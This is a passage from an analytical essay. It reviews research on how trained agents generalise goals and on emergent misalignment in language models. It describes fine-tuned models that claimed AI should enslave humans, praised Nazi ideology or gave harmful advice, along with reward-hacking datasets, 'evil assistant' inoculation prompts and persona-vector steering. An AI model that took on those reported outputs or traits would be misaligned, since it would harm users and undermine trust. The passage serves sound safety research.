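
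### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied salience together with the order of training. Their agents move through 8-by-8 mazes in which each cell has a 20 percent chance of being a wall. Each maze contains a goal object with a color (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

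The three colors and four shapes give 12 possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red and black goals. They left out blue goals in the second stage because red and blue are equivalent, each occupying one color grid. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. For later analyses they added agents whose mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earns nothing, bringing the total to 298.

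The test placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. With a new color (green) and two new shapes (circle and hollow diamond), there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, or 27,600 in total.

The agents could have behaved erratically in these tests. Those trained without distractors had only ever met one object at a time, so the reward gave them no reason to rank objects. To find out whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young tried to describe each agent by a single score for each object, with the probability of choosing A over B given by

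P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

This is a strict form of consistency. If an agent chooses A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often, it must choose A over C six times as often. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairings correctly predicted the preferred object in the remaining quarter 89.73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. This figure excludes near-ties, where the agent's choices between the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

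A network can be highly coherent without having a complicated motive. It would easily pass the test if it responded to each object with a certain strength and tended to head for whichever object produced the stronger response.

### Shape, color and what training leaves behind

The scores also showed which features the agents had learned to value. Shape usually mattered more than color, and the cross mattered most. Black mattered least, probably because the walls were black too. The preference for shape had exceptions, however. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

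Earlier studies found that networks of this type, which scan an image for local patterns, classify objects by shape more than by color. The yellow-line agents' preference for color doesn't necessarily contradict this, because shape is more likely to be salient when there are enough pixels to show it. In the agents' largest mazes, an object was only a few pixels across when it was visible at all, while Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square.

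Agents trained in two stages generally kept their values from the first stage, so they were not simply pursuing the most recently rewarded goal. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage.

The two stages interacted when their goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. In such cases, reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

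### Training as projection

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

A list *φ* of ones and zeros describes each object. It has one entry for each of the four colors and six shapes, so a red cross has a one for red and a one for cross. The ten numbers, *w*, stand for what the agent has learned, and a matrix *S*, the same for all agents, contains the saliences. The value of the goal object is

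*v* = *φ* · *Sw*,

and the modeled probability that the agent goes to it, rather than to nothing, is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*v*). The simulated training increases

*J* = *p* + *τ* · *h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The term *h*(*p*) is the entropy, which is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. It keeps *p* from reaching 1, and the constant *τ* sets the strength of this effect.

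To find the direction in which training moves *w*, one multiplies three derivatives:

- d*J*/d*p* = 1 + *τ* log((1 − *p*)/*p*) = 1 − *τv*
- d*p*/d*v* = *p*(1 − *p*)
- d*v*/d*w* = *S*ᵀ*φ*

The product is (1 − *τv*) · *p*(1 − *p*) · *S*ᵀ*φ*. Every update is therefore along the single direction *S*ᵀ*φ*, and the updates stop when *v* = 1/*τ*, which acts as a target value for the goal. If training starts from *w*₀, the result must be *w*₀ plus some multiple of *S*ᵀ*φ*. Requiring the goal to have its target value fixes that multiple:

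*w* = *w*₀ + [(1/*τ* − *φ* · *Sw*₀) / ‖*S*ᵀ*φ*‖²] · *S*ᵀ*φ*.

All the settings of *w* that give the goal its target value lie on a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. The direction *S*ᵀ*φ* is perpendicular to this hyperplane, so training moves *w* to the nearest point on it. This move, called a projection, is the smallest change to *w* that gives the goal its target value. A second stage projects the result onto the hyperplane for the second goal. The formula assumes that there is no distractor and that each stage runs to completion.

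The formula is simpler if each feature affects only its own value. Suppose that feature *i* has salience *sᵢ*. Each feature of the goal then receives a share of the missing value in proportion to its salience squared:

change in the value of feature *i* = (*sᵢ*² / sum of *s*² over the goal's features) × (target − current value of the goal).

The salience is squared because a salient feature's entry in *w* moves further and each unit of that movement adds more to the feature's value.

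### A worked example with crosses and rings

An invented example shows how this produces the observed patterns. Red has salience 1 and each shape has salience 2. All values start at zero, and the target is 4.

Training on a red cross has to supply a value of 4. The squared saliences of red and cross are 1 and 4, so red receives one fifth of the value, 0.8, and cross receives four fifths, 3.2. When training continues on a red ring, red already supplies 0.8, so only 3.2 remains to be learned. Red receives a fifth of that, 0.64, and rises to 1.44, while ring receives 2.56.

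| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 1.44 | 3.2 | 2.56 |

Training has not involved blue, so a blue cross is now worth 3.2 and a blue ring 2.56. The agent still prefers the cross, choosing it about 65 percent of the time when it goes to one of the two. It would even choose a red cross, worth 4.64, over the red ring it has just been trained to reach, worth 4.

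The second stage left the cross's value unchanged. Red's value rose because both goals were red. The ring ended below the 3.2 it would have reached from training on a red ring alone, because red already supplied part of the target. If the rings had come first, the final values of ring and cross would be swapped. If the second goal had instead been a blue ring, with blue as salient as red, the two goals would have shared no features, and each color would have ended at 0.8 and each shape at 3.2 in either order.

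Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts this effect.

### How well the model predicts preferences

The real model is more complicated than the example. Training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another, and entries in *S* represent these effects. In the fitted model, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, a shape the agents never saw in training. Features also differ in strength. Their squared saliences are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red is stronger than the diamond, which is consistent with the agent trained on a red diamond having valued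 red more.

Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and compared its predictions with those of simpler models. The table gives each model's average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed outcome frequencies.

| Model | All agents | Training sequences held out | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
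| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 |
| No effects between features | 0.1765 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

The full model does almost as well on training sequences it was not fitted to, so it has not merely memorized the data. It can also predict the results of two-stage training after being fitted only to one-stage agents. Its error is still higher than the roughly 0.09 that a model with separate scores for every agent and object could achieve. When Brown and Young counted only the episodes in which an agent reached one of the two objects, the full model correctly predicted the preferred object 79 percent of the time.

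The evidence is weakest on the order of training. A model that uses only the last stage does much worse than the full model, so the earlier stage clearly matters. But a model given both stages without their order does nearly as well as the full one. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully. The example with crosses and rings suggests why the difference is small. Training on both goals together until each reached its target would give red 1.33 and each shape 2.67. Only the preference between crosses and rings would disappear, and most other comparisons would have the same result.

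Brown and Young also used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of task, with at most two stages. Their model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects built from a color and a shape but may not suit other goals. They mention evidence that far longer training might weaken the influence of salience and earlier values. Projection gives no reason to expect earlier values to fade, since training on a goal that lacks a feature doesn't change that feature's value unless the features affect each other.

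Each agent was also trained with only one random seed, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a different seed alone could change an agent's preference. Brown and Young reply that their many combinations of colors and shapes serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. That is a reasonable defense of the average patterns, but a weaker one of their claims about individual agents, such as the one that kept its preference for blue diamonds.

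### Preferences without a repertoire

The main result holds despite these limits. The networks had no one's behavior to imitate, yet they acquired preferences that were mostly consistent, extended to colors and shapes absent from training, and could be predicted from what the agents had been trained to reach. So consistent preferences in new situations are not enough to show that a system has a persona.

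The first stage of training leaves the two-stage agents with one set of values, attached to features such as red and cross. The second stage adjusts that set, so the first stage affects what the second produces. A defender of persona explanations might answer that the first stage therefore gives the agents a repertoire, much as pretraining does for a language model. But the second stage had no alternative characters to choose among, and the maze agents formed their preferences without them.

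## Whether training on one task changes unrelated behavior

A maze agent that has learned to reach a red diamond will often go to other red objects too, because training gave value to red itself. Persona explanations predict something less obvious, that training one behavior will also change others that share nothing with it except the sort of person who shows them. This is their most distinctive prediction, because shared features alone wouldn't lead us to expect it.

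### From insecure code to harmful advice

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks of the same kind. The researchers also asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model scored the answers for harm and coherence.

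About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned. In some, the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so a general loss of safety training does not explain their behavior. Another comparison used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for flawed code, for example for educational purposes. This prevented the broad misalignment, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent that the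 training examples imply.

The effect does not depend on post-training either. Betley and colleagues found it in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained. That model answered every question with code, so they embedded their questions in a programming task. This made some answers hard to classify, such as a line of web code that displays the message "join my cult". The rates for this model are therefore uncertain, but the difference between training on secure and insecure code was large.

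Reinforcement learning can also make misalignment spread from a narrow task to unrelated behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes language models that became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers in narrow subjects. These models and maze agents were both trained by reward, but they differ in what they had learned beforehand.

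Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behavior they observed was diffuse and had no evident goal. The CoinRun agent kept moving right in level after level, while the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only some questions, and only some of the time.

### Old bird names and 38 states

The behaviors in emergent misalignment are all bad in some way, so a network might link insecure code to violent advice through a general notion of badness, without representing a kind of person. Marks and colleagues also discuss the bird names result, where this explanation does not apply. Using archaic bird names is not harmful, and neither is claiming that the United States has 38 states, as it did from 1876 to 1889.

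Marks and colleagues attribute the link between old bird names and old political facts to a kind of person, but a kind of document could also explain it. Old books contain both, so a network could represent the period of a text without representing its author. A model that treated the conversation as a page from an old book would make the same mistake as one playing a Victorian naturalist. Under either explanation, the network must have learned the link from human writing.

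### Asking for the unwanted behavior

If training on one task changes unrelated behavior because of what the training implies about the assistant, changing that implication should change the effect. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on examples with an added instruction that asked for an unwanted trait, then tested them without the instruction. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

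Tan and colleagues then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment for all three, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded one without that mention failed.

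Marks and colleagues explain inoculation by the persona rule, because insecure code written on request is no longer evidence of malice. The dataset of odd tastes fits this explanation less well, since people who like bad recorder music are not usually malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nevertheless "perceives" malign intent in these examples, but probably no one would have predicted this from what they know about people.

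They also propose a more general mechanism, that the instruction makes the training output less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the network to change. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the network chooses between two outputs and gives the trained one the probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*u*), where *u* is a score. Training tries to increase log *p*, and the push on the score is

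d(log *p*)/d*u* = 1 − *p*.

If the output has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1, so the same example changes the score only about a tenth as much.

This mechanism works without a persona, as the Spanish example shows, but it requires a network that already responds to the instruction. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned the associations. An agent that starts with random weights has no such associations, so nobody could inoculate it this way before its first training run.

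Inoculation does not always fully remove the misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, even though the training examples had not used that instruction. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculation hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the training data.

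### How well a single character fits

If fine-tuning selects a malicious character, we might expect the model to behave like that character fairly consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on six narrow datasets. They asked each fine-tuned model 350 questions to measure harmfulness. They also showed it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

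The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100 percent of the time. Given ten attempts at each question, they produced at least one harmful answer to 87 to 93 percent of the questions. The models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned description, yet they produced at least one harmful answer to 65, 92 and 97 percent of the questions, respectively. The two groups also differed when asked to pick out their own answers. The insecure-code model recognized 97 percent of its harmless answers but only 14 percent of its harmful ones, while the financial-advice model recognized 99 percent of its harmful answers.

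A defender of the persona account could reply that malicious people often claim to be good, so models that admit to being misaligned and models that deny it could both be malicious characters. But the account would not have predicted which datasets produce which kind of model. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some datasets strengthen traits that cause harmful behavior without much strengthening the traits that affect how a model describes itself.

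Fine-tuning may also damage the network's ability to play characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and repeated each question ten times. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings for 19 percent of its answers. This rose to 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code. Across four model families, answers to repeated questions also became less consistent, more so after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code.

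Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, meaning that the network gets worse at representing different characters and keeping them distinct. They found no detectable loss of general knowledge that would explain it. The original models rated care and fairness as unimportant when told to play toxic characters, whereas the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, mostly rated both highly. Adopting one of those toxic characters therefore wouldn't explain the change. However, much of the loss of repeatability also appeared after training on secure code, and a model could shift toward a malicious character while getting worse at representing others.

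In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) separated a network's internal activity into many features and looked for those that grew stronger during misalignment training. They then tested the effect of strengthening these features artificially, which is called steering. In one model, steering a single feature associated with a harmful persona produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice.

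Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated such features most strongly. They found fictional villains, stories of domination, and first-person accounts of abuse and vigilante violence. Further training on these texts did not reliably bring out the network's malicious personas, although it might be expected to if the texts had taught the network those personas. After light editing for format, the human-written documents produced at most 4.58 percent misaligned answers in any of three models, and in that case another 32 percent were incoherent. Fine-tuning the same model on questions and answers that another language model had written from the same documents produced up to 10.42 percent misaligned answers, with less than 10 percent incoherent.

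Synthetic examples based on random documents had a smaller effect, 3.96 percent in the model that had reached 10.42 percent, so the villainous content did matter. Vetter and colleagues cannot tell whether the rest of the difference comes from the question-and-answer format or from the language model's phrasing. The persona rule may partly explain why the human-written texts failed. Someone who writes a fan page about a villain is a fan, so training on the page need not make the Assistant villainous. This explanation works less well for first-person accounts. Other kinds of human-written data may still cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* as finding it after training on incorrect human answers, though with much incoherence.

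Other findings suggest that misalignment spreads to situations that resemble the training examples. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that the distance between a new prompt and the training examples, measured in the network's internal activity, strongly predicts how harmful the answer will be. If the models had taken on a character with stable values, their behavior should not depend so much on format. But internal activity may also reflect who the speaker seems to be, so the distance result doesn't rule out a persona.

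*Knowingly Wrong* also cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models learn broad misalignment because it is an easier solution to reach in training than misalignment confined to one subject. This resembles the explanation of wrong goals in mazes, but it doesn't explain why the broad solution is easier. One possible reason is that the network may already be able to simulate a misaligned persona.

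### What could spread in an agent trained from scratch

In language models, the spread of fine-tuning's effects to unrelated behavior seems to depend on connections that exist before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions for character traits appear early in pretraining. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of such directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero.

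An agent trained from scratch could not have learned such connections from people. Suppose researchers rewarded the agent in the keys-and-chests game for taking keys it did not need, then put a bystander in its path. The agent has never observed greedy people, and no reward has connected taking keys with harming anyone. A human observer might still expect it to be careless of the bystander, because greedy people are often careless of others.

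Training on keys could still change the agent's behavior in other situations that share features with the training task. The agent might approach other small yellow objects, or take longer detours to collect things. It might even run into the bystander if the bystander looked like a key. That would be harmful, but it would happen because the two images look alike. Changing the bystander's color could prevent it, but would make little difference if the agent were acting as a greedy character.

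Reward might also create broader connections. A network trained on many games in which attacking other figures earns reward could develop one internal variable that makes it more aggressive in all of them. Training in one game might then change its behavior in the others. One could reasonably call this variable a trait, although it would come from what the games reward rather than from how different kinds of people tend to behave. Training on one task could therefore still have broad effects in a network that has no human data, but not through connections that only human behavior could have taught it.

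No one appears to have published a test of whether reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch show anything like emergent misalignment, though a relevant experiment could exist under another name. The lack of a reported effect is therefore weak evidence that none occurs. The prediction that training these agents on one task won't change unrelated behavior through a shared trait comes from reasoning about how they learn.

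### A test with invented grammars

In the closest experiment, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026) trained a small language model from random weights on sequences of meaningless symbols instead of human writing. Each sequence begins with symbols that identify a task, followed by symbols that represent a series of three to six hidden items. The task determines which items belong in the answer. A "domain" determines which items can occur and which can follow which, much as a topic does in ordinary text.

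Every task has two valid answers, which in one task are the last item and the first item. Askin and colleagues arbitrarily labeled one answer to each task "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They pretrained the network on both kinds of answer, fine-tuned it to give aligned answers to all tasks, and then trained it for ten updates on misaligned answers to a single task in a single domain.

In one run, that task was to choose an item that occurs only once (aligned) or one that occurs repeatedly (misaligned). On this task, the share of misaligned answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one almost unrelated to the training domain. The share also rose by 59 to 78 points on a task about the most and least frequent items, and by 28 to 39 points on the task about the last and first items. It barely changed on a task about majority items.

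Askin and colleagues attribute this pattern to similar ways of selecting items by position or count. This explanation is incomplete, since the majority task also requires counting. Their second experiment supports it better. They built four tasks of the same form around sets of items that overlapped to different degrees, and misalignment spread more to the tasks with greater overlap. Similarity between domains mattered less.

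Training on one task can therefore change behavior on others, even in a network that has learned nothing about people. Askin and colleagues also made the network give more misaligned answers by adding a single direction to its internal activity. At the strongest setting, aligned answers fell from 96 to 23 percent across all combinations of task and domain. This direction cannot represent any kind of person, although researchers often cite such directions in language models as evidence of a persona.

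The network in this experiment still differs from a maze agent because it learned to predict symbols, not to earn reward. It had also learned to give aligned answers to all the tasks together, which may have created a shared mechanism for switching between the two kinds of answer. Without that stage, training on one task might have affected the others less.

### Separating shared features from shared traits

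An experiment could make the two explanations predict different results by controlling which habits go together. For example, a game could have three kinds of rooms. In the key room, the player can take surplus keys or leave them. In the tool room, the player can take or leave yellow tools that look like keys. In the corridor, where nothing resembles anything in the key room, the player can knock over a bystander or step around them.

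Researchers would first train three networks to imitate many scripted players. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona by what persists across one speaker's documents, and the equivalent here would be what persists in one player's behavior across rooms. Each player would therefore go through several rooms in a row, so that its behavior in one helps the network predict its behavior in the next.

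Three networks would be trained on data in which half the players take surplus keys and half knock over the bystander. In the first network's data, 80 percent of the players who take surplus keys would also knock over the bystander, compared with 20 percent of the other players. In the second network's data, half of each group would do so. In the third network's data, 20 percent of the players who take surplus keys would knock over the bystander, compared with 80 percent of the others. A fourth network would learn only from reward, which would be the same whether or not it knocked the bystander over.

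The researchers would then reward all four networks for taking surplus keys, using only the key room, and test them in the corridor.

| Earlier training | Knocking over the bystander, if only shared features matter | Knocking over the bystander, if traits spread |
|---|---|---|
| Key-takers usually knock the bystander over | Little change | Rises from 50 toward 80 percent |
| The two habits are unrelated | Little change | Stays near 50 percent |
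| Key-takers usually step around | Little change | Falls from 50 toward 20 percent |
| Reward only | Little change | Little change |

The comparison between the first and third networks matters most. They would have seen the same rooms and received the same reward for taking keys, so shared features could not explain why their behavior changed in opposite directions. The tool room would check the method. If taking tools was unrelated to taking keys among the scripted players, an increase in taking tools would show that behavior had spread through appearance. Both kinds of spread could occur in the same network.

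If the first network knocked over bystanders more often and the third did so less often, that would show that trait-based spread requires only a record of players whose habits go together, without language or real people. If the network trained only on reward also began knocking over bystanders much more often, a record of other players' habits could not explain the increase, and the researchers would have to look for a connection in the game or in the network itself.

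## What the networks store: goals in game agents, character traits in language models

If training on one task changes unrelated behavior, something in the network must connect the two. Researchers have found internal signals in maze, puzzle and chess agents, as well as in language models, and editing these signals changes behavior. The signals represent very different things in game agents than in language models.

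These studies mostly examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output. Unlike weights, activations change with every input. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that tries to predict something, such as the agent's next move, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers edit the activations and check whether behavior changes to match the edit.

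### How the maze network tracks the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. The researchers tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region, where it had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so it was not simply seeking the corner.

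Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy where the agent would go. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after allowing for the number of steps. Because of the walls, straight-line distance is irrelevant to an agent trying to take the shortest route, so Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. This finding is less secure than their others because, in a similar analysis of 13 networks with different training regions, straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

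About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, looked for channels that became active at its location, and found 11 by eye.

They then copied those channels' activations from one maze into the network while it was processing another. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly encode the location of the cheese.

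Editing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure this control, the researchers removed the cheese, chose a target square and calculated how readily the edited agent would go straight there. For a path of *t* steps, with π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*) as the probability of the correct move at step *i*, the score is

*P* = (π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) · π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) · … · π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁))^(1/*t*).

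In 13-by-13 mazes the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These scores are averages per step, and at 0.7 per step an agent has only about a 3 percent chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were especially hard targets. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

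Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but another of their experiments suggests that the channels register where the cheese is, while other parts of the network determine how strongly the agent is drawn to it. They subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference from the network made the agent ignore the cheese, usually as if it were hidden. Adding an extra copy of the difference did not make the agent pursue the cheese more.

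A similar vector for the top right corner increased the agent's pull toward the corner when added, but subtracting it did not weaken that pull. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The network thus has at least two partly separate pulls, whose influence depends on the maze.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Agents playing the puzzle game Sokoban have to plan further ahead. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent by reward alone. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent had no search procedure written by engineers. Its network was recurrent, meaning it carried activations over from one step to the next.

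The researchers guessed that a network that plans would store, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Probes given only one square's activations predicted both directions far better than probes given the raw board. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

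Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to represent "never" on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent itself took the long route in 98.8 percent of cases, and it pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 percent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 percent of cases for the agent's route and 4.1 percent for the box's.

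In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy on harder levels. Their edits to the network's plan changed the agent's action as intended about half the time. When they stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The edit had changed the plan but not the network's tendency to get boxes onto targets. They looked for a stored estimate of how good each plan was and found none, so they suspect, with low confidence, that the network does not compare finished plans and pick the best.

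Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network forms its plan. Individual channels stand for directions, and a high value at a square means a box or the agent will move in that direction from there. Erasing the information 59 such channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. The network's weights start paths at the boxes and the targets and extend them one square at a time, while negative values at obstacles cut back paths that lead nowhere. The researchers found similar channels and weights in four more networks.

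If this description is right, the agent's goal lies partly in weights that start a path at every target, so it is not a separate item that someone could find and rewrite. An editor can easily move a path, but giving the agent a different goal would require changing how the network builds paths.

### Foresight and caution in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. The full engine uses a search procedure, but its network plays strongly without one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network had learned to look ahead on its own.

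The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it does not. Each has a single winning line: a move, the opponent's reply, and a third move that follows up on the first. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the board to make the winning move less attractive. They then copied activations from the altered board into the network's processing of the original, one square at a time.

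The square where a piece would land on the third move was unusually important to the network's choice of first move. Replacing that square's activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55. One component often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in this component to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92 percent accuracy.

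Because the puzzles are difficult tactical positions, these results show what Leela can do in such positions, not what it does on every move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker signs of the same process as far as the seventh move, and evidence that Leela considers alternative lines.

Look-ahead does not always determine Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela would play if its processing stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, stopping at a middle layer would have produced the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output was a quieter move. The signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too, but the later layers increasingly favored moves that protected Leela's king and reduced the opponent's threats. Steering the network to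 give those threats less weight recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions.

Leela's training objective did not require this caution. Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it gave an average of 93.1 percent of its weight to the winning move. They suggest that playing safe, which is sensible in ordinary positions, carried over to rare ones where it is a mistake, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right.

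A chess player would call Leela cautious, which makes its caution the closest thing to a character trait in any of these game agents. Leela learned from its own games, so it did not become cautious by imitating cautious people. The researchers measured caution with formulas from another chess program and calculated which change in activations would reduce it. This shows they could push the network toward bolder play, but they did not find a stored trait, and how the network represents safety remains an open question.

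### Directions for character traits

In language models, researchers have looked for traits directly. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, instructed a model to show a trait, such as being evil, and then to show its opposite. As *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes the method, another model scores the answers, and only coherent answers that clearly fit the instruction count. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

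*v* = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite.

Adding *v* to the model's activations during generation strengthens the trait, and subtracting *v* weakens it. Chen and colleagues also found that when fine-tuning changed a model's personality, its activations shifted along the corresponding vector.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues split activations into many features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, as Vetter and colleagues later did. Without choosing a trait in advance, they looked for features that grew stronger when narrow fine-tuning misaligned GPT-4o. The most influential one responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

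*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared whole characters instead of single traits. The researchers had several models play a wide range of roles and recorded the activations for each. The direction along which the roles differed most ran from roles like the usual Assistant to roles very unlike it. Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it more willing to identify as someone or something else. The same direction exists in models that have only been through pretraining, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

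### When the traits form

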